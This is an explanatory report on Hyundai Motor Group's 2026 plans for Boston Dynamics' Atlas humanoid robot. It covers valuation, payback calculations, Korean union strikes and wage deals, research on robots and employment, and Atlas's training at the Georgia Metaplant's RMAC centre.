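Talk of taking Boston Dynamics public grew during the year. In May, Jones described the company as working toward a listing while losing much of its leadership. Its chief executive, Robert Playter, retired in February, and the heads of operations and strategy followed. Former employees said the board had pushed executives out because the company's lead over competitors was shrinking. They also described pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai sooner.

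Song was more reserved that month, telling investors that it was too early to discuss a listing and that the companies had not decided when to list or whether to seek outside money, according to the Miami Herald. Kia's part in producing humanoids was also undecided. Song expected Hyundai Motor and Kia to divide the investment according to how much each would benefit. Kia's bill would then depend on how many robots its own factories use, which may be one reason it has not published a number for West Point.

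By July, Lee reported that the market expected a listing around 2028. He put the company's current value at about 30 trillion won, or $20 billion, with forecasts of more than 100 trillion won after a listing. But the SoftBank deal, at $325 million for 9.65%, values the whole company at about $3.4 billion, which is three times the 2021 valuation but a sixth of Lee's figure.

The two values need not contradict each other. A put option's price is usually set by contract, here one the parties had signed earlier, so it may not reflect what a new investor would pay. But SoftBank could choose whether to sell, and it is hard to see why it would accept $325 million for shares worth six times as much unless it could not get that higher price elsewhere. Its agreement with Hyundai may have restricted other sales. The Group's statement also explains the term "call option", a right to buy, which suggests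 that Hyundai might have been able to force the sale. The $20 billion figure is best treated as a market estimate that nobody has yet paid.

Internal orders cannot justify a $20 billion valuation. At Goldman's starting price of $120,000, all 25,000 robots would bring in $3 billion of revenue over several years, before any costs. The valuation therefore assumes large sales to outside customers. The owners of a company preparing to list also have a reason to talk about tens of thousands of robots.

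### What a robot costs

Atlas had no official price in the summer of 2026, but two estimates circulated. Goldman estimated that the parts for one Atlas cost about $74,850, and it expected a price of about $120,000 at first, falling to about $70,000 as production grows. The later price is below the current cost of parts, so the forecast depends on cheaper components, especially actuators. As an investment bank, Goldman earns fees from share trading and stock market listings, so it benefits from investors' interest in the robot industry.

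Carscoops gives an estimate of $130,000. According to Live in the Future's *$5.07 an Hour*, that estimate came from a South Korean government research institute and reached a wider public through *The Wall Street Journal*. The article does not name the institute, so the basis for the figure is hard to judge. Both estimates are far above the $20,000 to $30,000 that Elon Musk has predicted for Tesla's Optimus humanoid, according to Notebookcheck's *Replacing workers with Atlas humanoid robots may not be feasible*. Musk is promoting his own product, and his figure assumes production in the millions.

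### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

A robot pays for itself once the labour it saves has covered its price, its installation and its upkeep. In years:

payback = (P + I) / (s × H × w − m)

P is the robot's price and I is the cost of installing it. s is its speed relative to a person's, so 0.5 means it does half as much work per hour. H is the number of hours it works in a year, w is the hourly cost of the labour it saves, including benefits, and m is the yearly cost of upkeep.

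This payback estimate assumes a robot that costs $150,000 including installation, works 4,000 hours a year (two shifts), replaces labour that costs $40 an hour and needs $20,000 of upkeep a year. The assumed price would fit Goldman's $120,000 plus $30,000 for installation. At human speed, the robot saves $160,000 of labour a year, or $140,000 after upkeep, and pays for itself in 1.1 years. At half speed, it saves $60,000 after upkeep and takes 2.5 years. At a quarter of human speed, it saves $20,000 and takes 7.5 years, which may be longer than the robot lasts.

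The next table puts in the published price estimates and keeps the other assumptions, with $30,000 for installation.

| Price estimate | Human speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000 (South Korean institute) | 1.1 years | 2.7 years | 8 years |
| $120,000 (Goldman, at first) | 1.1 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| $70,000 (Goldman, in mass production) | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 5 years |

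The robot's speed affects the payback period more than its price does here. Going from quarter speed to half speed shortens the payback period by two thirds, because upkeep costs the same however much work the robot does. Cutting the price from $120,000 to $70,000 shortens the payback period by one third.

The number of shifts has an equally strong effect. On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, a robot working at human speed pays for itself in 2.5 years and one at half speed in 7.5 years, while one at a quarter of human speed never does. If the half-speed robot works around the clock, or 6,000 hours a year, it pays for itself in 1.5 years. The Metaplant is planned to run day and night by 2028, which would make it a much better place for an expensive robot than a plant with one shift.

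Atlas would take longer to pay for itself if the Group took it to South Korea, where labour costs less. Live in the Future gives about $32.50 an hour for a Hyundai worker in Ulsan. At that rate, the half-speed robot would pay for itself in 3.3 years instead of 2.5.

The article's headline figure for Atlas is $5.07 an hour, 84% less than the worker. If that figure is only the $130,000 price spread over five years, the robot would have to work more than 5,100 hours a year. The comparison also treats an hour of robot work as equal to an hour of human work. At a quarter of human speed, the robot would cost about $20 to do what a worker does in an hour, not counting upkeep, installation or the wages of whoever helps it when it gets stuck.

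That help can be expensive. The 90% figure from the 2025 trial could mean 12 failures an hour. If each took a minute to fix, the work would take a fifth of one person's time and cost $32,000 a year over two shifts, more than the assumed upkeep. The payback period for a robot working at human speed would rise from 1.1 to 1.4 years. At half speed, a robot would fail less often per hour but also save less money, so its payback period would rise from 2.5 to 3.4 years.

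Boston Dynamics told investors in May that its customers recover their money in two years on average. Those customers have Spot and Stretch, so the figure is no evidence about Atlas, although Carscoops reports that Hyundai believes Atlas can also pay for itself within two years. Under the assumptions above, Atlas would have to work at about 40% of human speed if it ran around the clock, 59% on two shifts, or 119% on one. The speeds that humanoids have reached in other car factories are therefore a better guide to whether Atlas can meet the two-year target than any price estimate.

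The Group also plans to offer a subscription. A half-speed robot working two shifts saves $80,000 of labour a year, so a customer gains only if the fee, including maintenance, is below about $6,700 a month.

The formula also applies only if the factory saves labour. It does so when a robot takes over a sorting job and the person who did it moves to another task that needed doing. But if Kia keeps the same people and builds the same number of cars, it saves nothing on wages, even if the robot reduces the strain on workers' backs.

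## How Hyundai and Kia workers responded to the robots, January to December 2026

Workers in South Korea objected most loudly to Atlas in 2026, though Hyundai Motor Group has not yet set a date for using the robot at any factory there. Hyundai Motor and Kia each bargain in South Korea with a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union. Neither branch represents anyone at the Georgia plants. In late August, the Hyundai branch had 39,638 members and the Kia branch had 24,710.

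### The Hyundai union's first objections

On 22 January, 17 days after the Group presented the production Atlas in Las Vegas, the Hyundai union warned of "employment shocks" in a letter to members, quoted in ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). The union wrote that "not a single robot using new technology" could enter the workplace without an agreement between union and management. This would give the union a veto over new robots without permanently banning them.

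Much of the union's case was about cost. Staffing one job around the clock takes three workers, who cost 300 million won a year at an average salary of 100 million won. According to *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼”* (김, 2026), the union argued that a robot costs only its upkeep once the company has bought it. *When Atlas Enters the Factory, Is Korean Society Ready?* (Lee, 2026) reported that the union put the price of an Atlas at two to three years of one worker's pay and its upkeep at about 14 million won a year. On those figures, the robot would pay for itself in about a year, but only if it worked as fast as a person, day and night. Boston Dynamics has published no evidence that Atlas can do this.

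The union also complained that Hyundai was moving work abroad. It blamed the Metaplant for a shortage of work at two of Hyundai's Korean plants, and saw the expansion in Georgia as showing an "obvious intention" to relocate production, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). This helps explain why people in Ulsan, Hyundai's main factory city in South Korea, worry about robots near Savannah. American tariffs already give Hyundai a strong reason to build cars in Georgia, and cheaper production there would give it another, even if Atlas never works in Ulsan.

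Hyundai replied that the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid. Much of the public sided with the company. Lee described online comments calling the union "21st-century Luddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early 1800s. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, made the same comparison on 29 January and said society had to adapt quickly. The union had defenders too. Kim Byung-Kwon, head of the Green Transition Institute, a Korean think tank, blamed the conflict on the government bodies that were supposed to build a consensus on AI before it reached the factories.

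Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, told Korea JoongAng Daily that companies should win Korean unions' support, and pointed to Germany, where strong unions support robots. But German employees also have a legal right to be informed and consulted about new technology through elected works councils, and Korean workers were asking for something similar.

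### Robots, pay and retirement in the wage talks

Hyundai's annual wage talks began on 6 May. The union's demands included "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI", as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. The union wanted explicit assurances that new technology would not eliminate jobs or worsen working conditions.

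The union asked for a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit. Lee put the bonus at more than 3 trillion won, which is about 75 million won each if divided equally among some 40,000 members. The union also wanted a retirement age of 65 instead of 60 and, according to Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026), a full monthly salary that stayed fixed regardless of hours worked or cars built.

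Some of these demands would also protect workers against automation. A fixed salary would protect their income if robots reduced their hours. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, reads the retirement demand in a similar way. If Hyundai intends to shrink its workforce by not replacing retirees, later retirement would keep more people on the payroll for longer. That may be part of the motive, but a simpler one is that workers retire at 60 and have to wait several years for the state pension. In 2025, the Kia union had asked for a retirement age that matched the pension age.

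On 24 June, more than 86% of the Hyundai union's members voted for a strike. The state mediation committee suspended its work the next day, which gave the union the legal right to walk out.

### Sixty hours of strikes

The first strike began on 13 July, when workers on both shifts left two hours early for three days. By 21 August the union had struck 15 times, for a total of 60 hours, according to 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*. One of those strikes lasted a full eight-hour shift. Because both shifts took part, the production lines stopped for about 120 hours.

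Hyundai Motor's South Korean union held an eight-hour strike on 21 August, its first full strike since 2016. Workers rallied outside Hyundai's headquarters in Seoul for a higher retirement age and job protection against AI and automation, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union stages first full strike in a decade* (2026).

Estimates of the strike's cost differ. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry sources for a loss of about 55,200 cars and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts lost sales at more than 1 trillion won. Divided by 55,200 cars, the higher figure comes to 42 million won per car (about $30,000) and the lower one to 18 million won (about $13,000). Only the first is a believable average price for a Hyundai, so the lower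 estimate probably leaves out part of the strike. Both estimates measure lost sales, which are much larger than lost profit, and Hyundai can recover some of those sales by building the cars later.

### Was it a strike about robots?

In July Hyundai denied reports linking the stoppages to Atlas, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*. The company said that the union's demands centred on wages, bonuses and retirement, and that the talks did not cover the possible use of robots at Korean sites. It also said that the first humanoids would go to the Metaplant and that it would discuss any wider use with workers' representatives.

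The company was right about the location, but the rest of its reply is hard to reconcile with the union's list of demands. According to Pearl, Byun Jun-hwan, one of the union's main negotiators, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the robot plan was a sticking point and that workers needed safeguards. Hyundai's statement is true only in the narrow sense that nobody was negotiating over particular robots for a particular Korean plant.

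Still, money was probably the main cause of the 2026 strike. In his September summary of the dispute, 최 lists the disputed issues as pay and bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, and does not mention robots. The union had struck for 16 hours in 2025, before the Group announced plans to deploy Atlas at the Metaplant in 2028. A strike in 2026 was likely even without Atlas, though the robot gave the union another reason to hold out and brought the strike far more attention abroad.

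### What the August deal says about robots and jobs

Hyundai and the union reached a tentative deal early on 25 August, 111 days after the talks began.

| Subject | Union's demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI and robots | Guaranteed employment and working conditions | Shared information and a joint response to change |
| Performance bonus | 30% of net profit | 400% of monthly base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
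| Monthly base pay | Increase | 100,000 won more (about $72) |
| Retirement age | 65 | 65, if the law changes |
| Regular bonus | Increase | Postponed to the 2027 talks |

Hyundai said both sides accepted that the company needs to adopt physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots) and robotics to stay competitive and survive. They agreed to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes", respond together to changes in the industry, and work together on productivity and manufacturing competitiveness.

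The reported terms contain no veto over robots, no guarantee of employment and no limit on how many robots Hyundai may use. In January the union had insisted that no robot could come in without its agreement, but in August it settled for information. Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* suggests that this eased some of the workers' concerns, but information only helps if the union can act on it. The union may be able to do so outside the deal because, according to Darth Sahara, a labour law that took effect in 2026 lets unions seek to bargain over company decisions that substantially change working conditions.

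The deal is more concrete on jobs, committing Hyundai to hire 200 technical workers in the second half of 2027 and another 300 in 2028. Lee presents this as a response to fears of job losses. At the same time, Hyundai is rebuilding one of its plants and another production line and has to move many people between jobs, as 홍 (2026) reported in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의*.

The 500 hires equal 1.3% of the union's membership, and the deal sets no minimum size for the workforce. If members' careers lasted 35 years and their ages were evenly spread, about 1,100 would retire each year. Hyundai could then hire all 500 people and still shrink its workforce to make room for robots without laying anyone off.

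The company also agreed to drop ten damages claims and asset seizures over the union's earlier protests, according to *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026). Members approved the deal on 31 August with 61.55% of the votes cast, or 48.4% of the whole membership, because more than a fifth did not vote. The 2027 talks give the union another chance to raise the subject of robots before the first Atlas is due at the Metaplant.

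### The Kia union's demands

Kia's union had raised AI before Hyundai's did. During wage talks in September 2025, it proposed a joint "AI Committee" with management to protect jobs and labour rights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Union Calls for "AI Committee"*. Management answered that the existing Employment Stability Committee, where the two sides discuss matters such as how much each plant builds, could handle the subject. An unnamed industry insider said a new committee would also create new posts for union officials.

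Kia's union asked for much more in 2026. *Kia Union Demands Job Guarantees Amid AI, Robotics Push* (Kim, 2026) reported in early May that the union wanted a clause guaranteeing everyone's employment whenever Kia brings in new technology, machinery or projects. The union also wanted Kia to make batteries, motors and other key parts for electric cars in South Korea, and demanded that the board get the union's agreement before making investment decisions at home or abroad.

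The demand for a say over foreign investment could have affected Kia's factory in West Point. Kia had announced its plan to use Atlas there less than a month earlier, and a union with that power might have delayed the plan's funding or attached conditions to it.

As at Hyundai, the main demands of Kia's union were about pay and hours. It asked for 149,600 won more in monthly base pay, a 4.5-day week, retirement at 65 and a bonus equal to 30% of operating profit. Based on Kia's 2025 results, the bonus would total about 2.7 trillion won, or some 110 million won per member. On 23 July, 82% of all members voted for a strike, as NewsTomato's *기아 노조, 파업 찬성 82% 가결…중노위·노사 교섭은 ‘지속’* (2026) reported. That was 92.5% of those who voted.

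Kia's union planned stoppages of two to four hours per shift for 26 to 28 August, but called them off after reaching a deal with the company the evening before, according to 송 (2026), in *파업 하루 앞두고"…기아, 6년 연속 무분규 잠정합의*. Carscoops' *Hyundai Workers Go On Strike For The First Time In A Decade* had reported that Kia employees walked off the line on 21 August. That seems to be a misunderstanding. Kia workers joined the rally in Seoul that day, but their union's stoppages were not due to start until 26 August, and Kia counts 2026 as its sixth year in a row without a strike.

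Kia and the union signed a separate agreement on job security alongside the wage deal. They promised to build a safety culture, respond jointly to changes in the industry, and strengthen the company's competitiveness to keep jobs secure, according to Financial News' *Kia reaches tentative wage agreement for sixth straight year* (2026). The reported terms do not include the employment guarantee, the AI Committee or the say over investment.

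Kia union members approved the wage deal with 64.1% of the vote on 28 August and the collective agreement with 63.1%, which settled the company's 2026 negotiations (홍, 2026, *기아 노사, 임단협 최종 타결*). The reported terms do not prevent Kia from using Atlas in Georgia or require it to protect jobs there.

### Who speaks for workers in Georgia?

Both Georgia plants opened without a union. American employers have to bargain over working conditions only if their workers have chosen a union, so without one, Kia can bring robots into its West Point plant without negotiating. Federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but the rule does not apply when they move people to other jobs or leave vacancies unfilled.

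The United Auto Workers (UAW), the main American car workers' union, began a drive in November 2023 to organise workers at 13 carmakers without union contracts, including Hyundai. It won a vote at Volkswagen's plant in Tennessee in April 2024 and lost one at Mercedes-Benz in Alabama the next month. In April 2024, Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, and five other southern governors warned that unions would put jobs at risk. Kemp signed a law that denies certain state incentives to companies that recognise a union without a secret ballot.

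Managers at the Metaplant have mostly talked about what robots can't do, such as work that depends on a sense of touch. But Atlas's first job, parts sequencing, depends less on touch than fitting a wiring harness does, so the people who sort parts have little reason to feel reassured.

Public incentives give the Metaplant's workers some protection. Hyundai promised 8,100 jobs by 2031 as part of an incentive package worth roughly $2 billion, and Georgia can reclaim some of that money if the company falls short. Hyundai had about 3,800 jobs at the end of 2025 and still had some 4,300 to add, so it has a strong reason to keep hiring during the first three years of Atlas's planned deployment. However, the promise doesn't protect any particular kind of work. Hyundai could use robots for all its parts sorting and still meet the target by hiring people for a second and third shift.

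West Point has less protection of this kind. Kia promised about 2,500 jobs when it chose the site in 2006, and it now employs over 3,200 people there. Even if that promise still applied, Kia could cut about 700 jobs without breaking it.

### Do factory robots cost jobs?

The Korean unions argue that a company buys a robot to avoid paying a worker. Hyundai argues that robots take over tasks that hurt people, while workers move into jobs training and looking after the robots. Research on earlier factory robots gives each side some support.

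The best-known American study supports the unions. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compared local labour markets across the United States from 1990 to 2007, based on how many of their jobs were in industries where robots were spreading. To separate the effect of robots from local economic trouble, it used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict each area's exposure. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Nationally, that is roughly three jobs lost per robot.

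Germany had many more robots per worker, and total employment there did not fall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, 2021) followed German workers from 1994 to 2014 and found that new service jobs made up for the losses in manufacturing. Workers already in the affected factories were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different job. Young people bore much of the loss, because factories hired fewer of them. If West Point follows the German pattern, its current employees will mostly keep their jobs, and the losers will be people in the area who would otherwise have been hired.

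Companies that buy robots often grow. *Robots and Firms*, a 2021 paper by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, compared Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots with similar ones that didn't. Within four years, adopters produced 20 to 25% more and increased employment by about 10%, while firms without robots lost jobs. Firms with good prospects are more likely to invest in robots, and it is hard to fully rule out that this explains some of the difference.

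The Spanish result fits the unions' fears about the Metaplant rather well. If Atlas robots help the Georgia plants grow, jobs in West Point could be safe, but the Group's own South Korean factories, such as those in Ulsan or Gwangmyeong, could lose work and jobs.

Evidence also supports Hyundai's claim about dangerous work. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Rania Gihleb and colleagues (2022) found that American areas with more exposure to robots had fewer workplace injuries. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between areas, was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. But these areas also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol. In Germany, the researchers found that exposure to robots was associated with less physically demanding work and less disability, without the harm to mental health. Robots can evidently make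 factory work safer, but their wider effects seem to depend on what happens to the people they displace.

The promise of new jobs in training and maintenance is weaker. If a robot fails 12 times an hour, as the 2025 trial may imply, and each failure takes a minute to fix, one helper could look after five robots. Those five robots would do the work of five people at human speed, or two and a half people at half speed, and create one job in either case. Engineers are also trying to make the robots more reliable, which would reduce the number of helpers. Some people will record demonstrations and repair hardware, but a robot that needed as much human work as it saved would not be worth buying.

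The remaining work may also become harder. Lee cites a Federation of Korean Trade Unions survey of call centres where AI had taken over the first contact with customers. Staff handled 13.9% fewer calls, but the average call grew from 6.95 to 7.55 minutes because the simple ones no longer reached them. Total time on the phone fell by only about 6%. In a sorting area, robots could take the easy picks and leave people with the jammed boxes and tangled parts.

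Studies of earlier robots are not enough to predict how Atlas will affect employment. Most of those robots were fixed arms that welded, painted or lifted, often faster than a person. If Atlas is slower, each machine would replace fewer people. There is little reason to expect a machine that fills carts to match the American estimate of three jobs lost per robot, which would mean a loss of about 75,000 jobs if applied to the Group's 25,000 robots.

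Other differences suggest larger job losses. Companies usually install fixed arms when they build or refit a line, so the arms spread slowly and often come with extra production. Kia could add humanoids one station at a time, with less rebuilding. Workers displaced by welding robots could move into assembly and parts handling, which machines did badly, but the Group wants Atlas to learn those jobs.

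## Training Atlas for factory work in Georgia, June to November 2026

Atlas is learning its first factory job at the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), a training site within the Metaplant complex. By early December 2026, it had not started regular work on the production lines of either Georgia plant.

### Inside RMAC

Lee reported that RMAC began pilot operations in June and full operation on 22 September. Some accounts therefore date its opening to June and others to September. The centre replicates the working areas of a car factory so that Atlas can practise without holding up production. The robots are training there to prepare materials for the plant's logistics and to sequence parts.

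The best view of the inside comes from a documentary that Boston Dynamics produced with the Group and Bloomberg Media Studios and released on 30 September. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches laid out much as in a factory. Atlas stops at a car, bends down and lifts a wheel and tyre with both arms. It also carries parts away from a workbench and works around a car with a second Atlas, while researchers check monitors nearby. The companies chose what to show, so the film is good evidence of what the robots practise, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

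Neither company has said how many robots or trainers work at RMAC. In January, Boston Dynamics promised the centre a "fleet" within months. Former employees said the company was building four robots a month early in the year. At that rate, it would have built about 36 by the end of September, and it had to share them with Google DeepMind. It has been expanding production, so RMAC may have more robots than this rate implies, but a few dozen is more likely than a few hundred.

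Boston Dynamics plans to move RMAC to a new building on the same site in 2027, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). The building will be about ten times as large as the current one, whose size the companies haven't published.

In August, WardsAuto and fnnews (2026) both reported an earlier date from Hyundai Motor's investor day, saying that RMAC would grow tenfold by the end of 2026. The date probably came from the company, since two outlets are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. But putting up a new building of that size in four months would have been remarkably quick, so Hyundai more likely misstated the plan in August than delayed it in September.

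### How a task gets from RMAC to the line

The companies have described parts of the training process but haven't publicly shown all of it for any single task, so some of the steps below are inferred from the Group's plans and ordinary factory practice.

| Step | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|
| Choose the task | Sequencing is documented; the choice of individual parts is inferred |
| Build a copy of the work area | Documented |
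| Record examples by teleoperation | Documented |
| Train the network and feed results back | Documented |
| Test against time and error targets | Testing is documented; the targets are inferred |
| Try the robot near the line | Inferred, though the October 2025 trial is a precedent |
| Release it to the plant | Inferred |

The documentary shows Atlas lifting a wheel, although the Group hasn't said whether wheels are among the first parts it will sort. Wheels are rigid, and people find them tiring to lift. With its tyre, a wheel for a car of this size weighs roughly 20 to 30 kg, near the limit of what Atlas can carry all day.

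Staff would first set up the suppliers' pallets and the rack at the same heights and distances as in the plant. According to 설 (2026), in *[정의선 취임 6년] ②공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI*, the Group also uses data from its innovation centre in Singapore to check in advance how well Atlas can identify parts, plan its path from camera images and adapt to changing surroundings. The centre is a small factory where the Group tries out new production methods.

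Trainers then control the robot remotely to move wheels, which gives the network its examples. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* mentions motion-capture suits as well as virtual-reality headsets. After training, Atlas attempts the job without remote control. 최 reported that RMAC feeds successes and failures back into the AI model and sends the improved robots back to work.

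Hyundai told investors that RMAC then tests and verifies robots before they go into commercial production, but it has published no targets for speed or errors. The assembly line's pace gives a rough idea of the speed required. If the Metaplant builds its planned 580,000 cars a year on two equally busy lines, each running for 6,000 hours, a car would leave each line about every 75 seconds. A robot sorting a part that each car needs once, such as a set of roof racks, would have about 75 seconds per car. A robot sorting wheels would have less than 19 seconds for each one, because each car needs four.

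One line would use about 193 wheels an hour. If Atlas took 40 seconds per wheel, three robots could keep up, but adding robots wouldn't reduce the error rate. At a 90% success rate, someone would have to deal with about 19 failures an hour, compared with about two at 99% and one every five hours at 99.9%.

If each part needs about 25 hours of faultless picking to show an error rate below one in a thousand, testing a thousand different parts would take 25,000 robot-hours, or about a year for six robots working two shifts. Engineers would also have to repeat at least some of the tests each time they retrain the network, since a change that helps with wheels could make the robot worse at handling bumpers. The amount of testing may be one reason Boston Dynamics wants a much larger building.

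A robot that passed would presumably move to a sorting area in the plant itself, with people ready to step in. Atlas has already done something similar in an October 2025 roof-rack trial, which CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory* covers. Before regular work could start, the plant would have to connect the robot to its live production orders, approve its safety arrangements and train the staff who work around it. The companies haven't said who makes the final decision.

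### Published results

Neither Boston Dynamics nor the Group has published a speed, a success rate or a count of human interventions for any task at RMAC. The only performance figure for Atlas on factory work is still the "90%+ reliability" from the 2025 trial.

The company does publish figures for its other two robots. At GlobalFoundries' chip factory in Singapore, two Spots have made over 90,000 inspections since April, or around 200 a day each, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). They have walked about 900 km, with a mission success rate of 99%. Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes at customers' sites and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (3 December 2026). The logistics company DHL has reported up to 700 boxes an hour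 from a single robot.

| Robot and work | Speed or volume | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, large parts, 2025 trial | Not published | "90%+ reliability", undefined |
| Atlas, training at RMAC, 2026 | Not published | Not published |
| Spot, inspections in Singapore | About 200 a day per robot | 99% of missions |
| Stretch, unloading boxes | Up to 700 an hour | Not given in these reports |

Because the figures are missing, outsiders can't tell whether Atlas improved between June and November. Their absence doesn't show that Atlas is doing badly. RMAC had been fully running for barely ten weeks by the start of December, and Boston Dynamics has reason to keep its robot's speed from competitors.

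It is also unclear how much Atlas does by itself at RMAC, because there is no public figure for how often people take over. Atlas sorted roof racks without a human operator in 2025, but Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics vise un déploiement de 25 000 Atlas* (2026), an AI-written summary of an English article, says that the robots at RMAC are still teleoperated rather than autonomous. It treats this as a sign of how far humanoids are from real factory work, which reads too much into the teleoperation, since trainers have to control the robot to record examples, however capable it already is.

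Such a figure mattered for Stretch. *谁在改造波士顿动力？* (具身志, 2026), a history of Boston Dynamics, says warehouse managers told the company that the robot would bring in less money if one person had to stay with it to deal with interruptions, because that person would otherwise be looking after five to ten loading doors.

A common interruption was a stack of boxes collapsing when Stretch pulled one out. Boston Dynamics taught the robot to find the fallen boxes and put them on the conveyor. Recovery took too long at first because Stretch had to back away and take new pictures, so the engineers worked on speeding it up. Atlas will face many more kinds of interruption than Stretch, which only moves boxes.

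### The test at a chip factory

On 17 November, Boston Dynamics announced that GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, would test Atlas in its factories. GlobalFoundries is the first company outside the car industry to join the Atlas programme, according to EconoTimes' *Boston Dynamics Plans Spot Deployments at GlobalFoundries Facilities* (2026).

No Atlas had started work there by then. The Korea Daily wrote in its headline that the robot has been "deployed" and in a photo caption that testing is under way, but its article gives early 2027 as the start. The next day, the newspaper again wrote that field testing "will begin". The robots already working in GlobalFoundries' factories are Spots. The company has used them in Vermont for more than four years and more recently in Singapore, and it plans to expand their use across its plants, including those in New York and Dresden.

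The test has no fixed task yet, and one of its aims is to find jobs that Atlas could do in a chip factory. The companies also want to work out what conditions and customer requirements a real deployment would have to meet, and to start training the robot on particular tasks. GlobalFoundries hasn't said which rooms Atlas will enter. In Singapore, Spot does its inspections in the "subfab", the service area that houses the equipment that supports chip production. That would be an easier place to start than a cleanroom, where dust from a robot could ruin chips.

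Boston Dynamics sells Atlas as a general-purpose robot. In practice, as the test shows, this means that Atlas can be trained for many jobs, but a buyer can't yet just tell it what to do. Its body and much of its basic software can stay the same in a chip factory, which is an advantage over designing a new machine. But the companies still have to find a suitable job, collect training examples and prove that the robot does the job well enough to pay for itself.

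A company can build a robot before finding a job for it and still succeed. Boston Dynamics didn't originally design Spot for factory inspection, but early customers kept asking to fit it with thermal cameras and acoustic sensors, and the company built its business around those requests.

Stretch is a less encouraging precedent. In 2016, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas moving boxes, and warehouse companies phoned to say they needed such a machine. Instead of selling them Atlas, Boston Dynamics developed Handle, a robot that balanced on two wheels, but found that balancing and turning made it too slow. It replaced Handle with Stretch, which has a stable base. A specialised machine met the demand better than a humanoid, and the same could be true of any job that a customer needs done many times an hour in much the same way.

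The early 2027 start matches the date Boston Dynamics gave in January for adding customers. GlobalFoundries seems to be one of the customers that will help find tasks and train Atlas to do them before the customer pilots planned for 2028.

### From the Metaplant to West Point

최 reported in October that the Group intends to use work data and operating experience from the Metaplant when it brings Atlas to Kia's plant in the second half of 2029. Kia's chief executive expects the robot's skills to transfer easily because he considers the Group's plants very similar.

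The transfer depends on the Software-Defined Factory programme. Hyundai Motor Group put Alpesh Patel, a former McKinsey consultant, in charge of the programme in May. The Group plans to use the system to design the processes Atlas will work in and to collect the data the robots will learn from. In January, it described RMAC and the Software-Defined Factory together as a way to improve the robots with production data.

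West Point's robots would start with the network trained at RMAC and the Metaplant, and trainers would adapt it to West Point's parts and boxes. Data from West Point would then go into the next version, which could improve the robots at both plants. The companies have described sharing data but not retraining the network locally, so that step is an inference. They also haven't said who would do the retraining or whether West Point will have its own training area. The larger RMAC could have room for copies of West Point's workstations, which would let Kia prepare the robots while still adapting its plant.

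Sharing data helps most with rare problems. If a box arrives crushed once in every 10,000 picks, a robot that makes 48 picks an hour for 16 hours a day would encounter one about every 13 working days and need more than two and a half years to encounter 50. Ten robots that shared their recordings would encounter 50 in about three months, after which RMAC's staff could recreate the problem and teach every robot to deal with it. West Point would benefit from cases that had occurred only at the Metaplant.

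However, a bad update could reach both plants at once. A network retrained on crushed boxes from the Metaplant might do worse with the packaging at West Point. Kia would want to test each new version on a few robots first and be able to restore the old one. It could also keep a separate version for its own plant, but the more the two versions differ, the less each plant gains from the other's data.

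### Is the schedule still realistic?

The main dates haven't changed since April. In late October, 권 still gave 2028 for Atlas's first work at the Metaplant and 2030 for precision assembly, and 최 repeated the second half of 2029 for West Point. The wording of the first date is a little looser. In January the Group said Atlas would be at the Metaplant "by 2028", but in August fnnews reported that Hyundai planned to deploy it there "starting in 2028", which allows a start as late as the end of December that year. Only the RMAC building has a clearly later date, and that may be a correction.

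Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's work on the Alexa voice assistant, became chief executive of Boston Dynamics on 7 October, eight months after Robert Playter retired. Pearl (2026) pointed out in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* that Prasad's background is mainly in AI, not robotics. His task is to turn the company's robots into products that sell in large numbers. Neither he nor the Group has announced new dates since.

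The project has made visible progress. The training centre opened in the year the Group had promised, the robots are practising the right kind of work, and an outside customer has agreed to a test. Boston Dynamics also said in the September documentary that it had cut the cost of some components by 60 to 80% between the prototype and the production version. But 설 and 최 both listed safety, cost, accuracy and the durability to work long hours among the things Atlas still has to prove.

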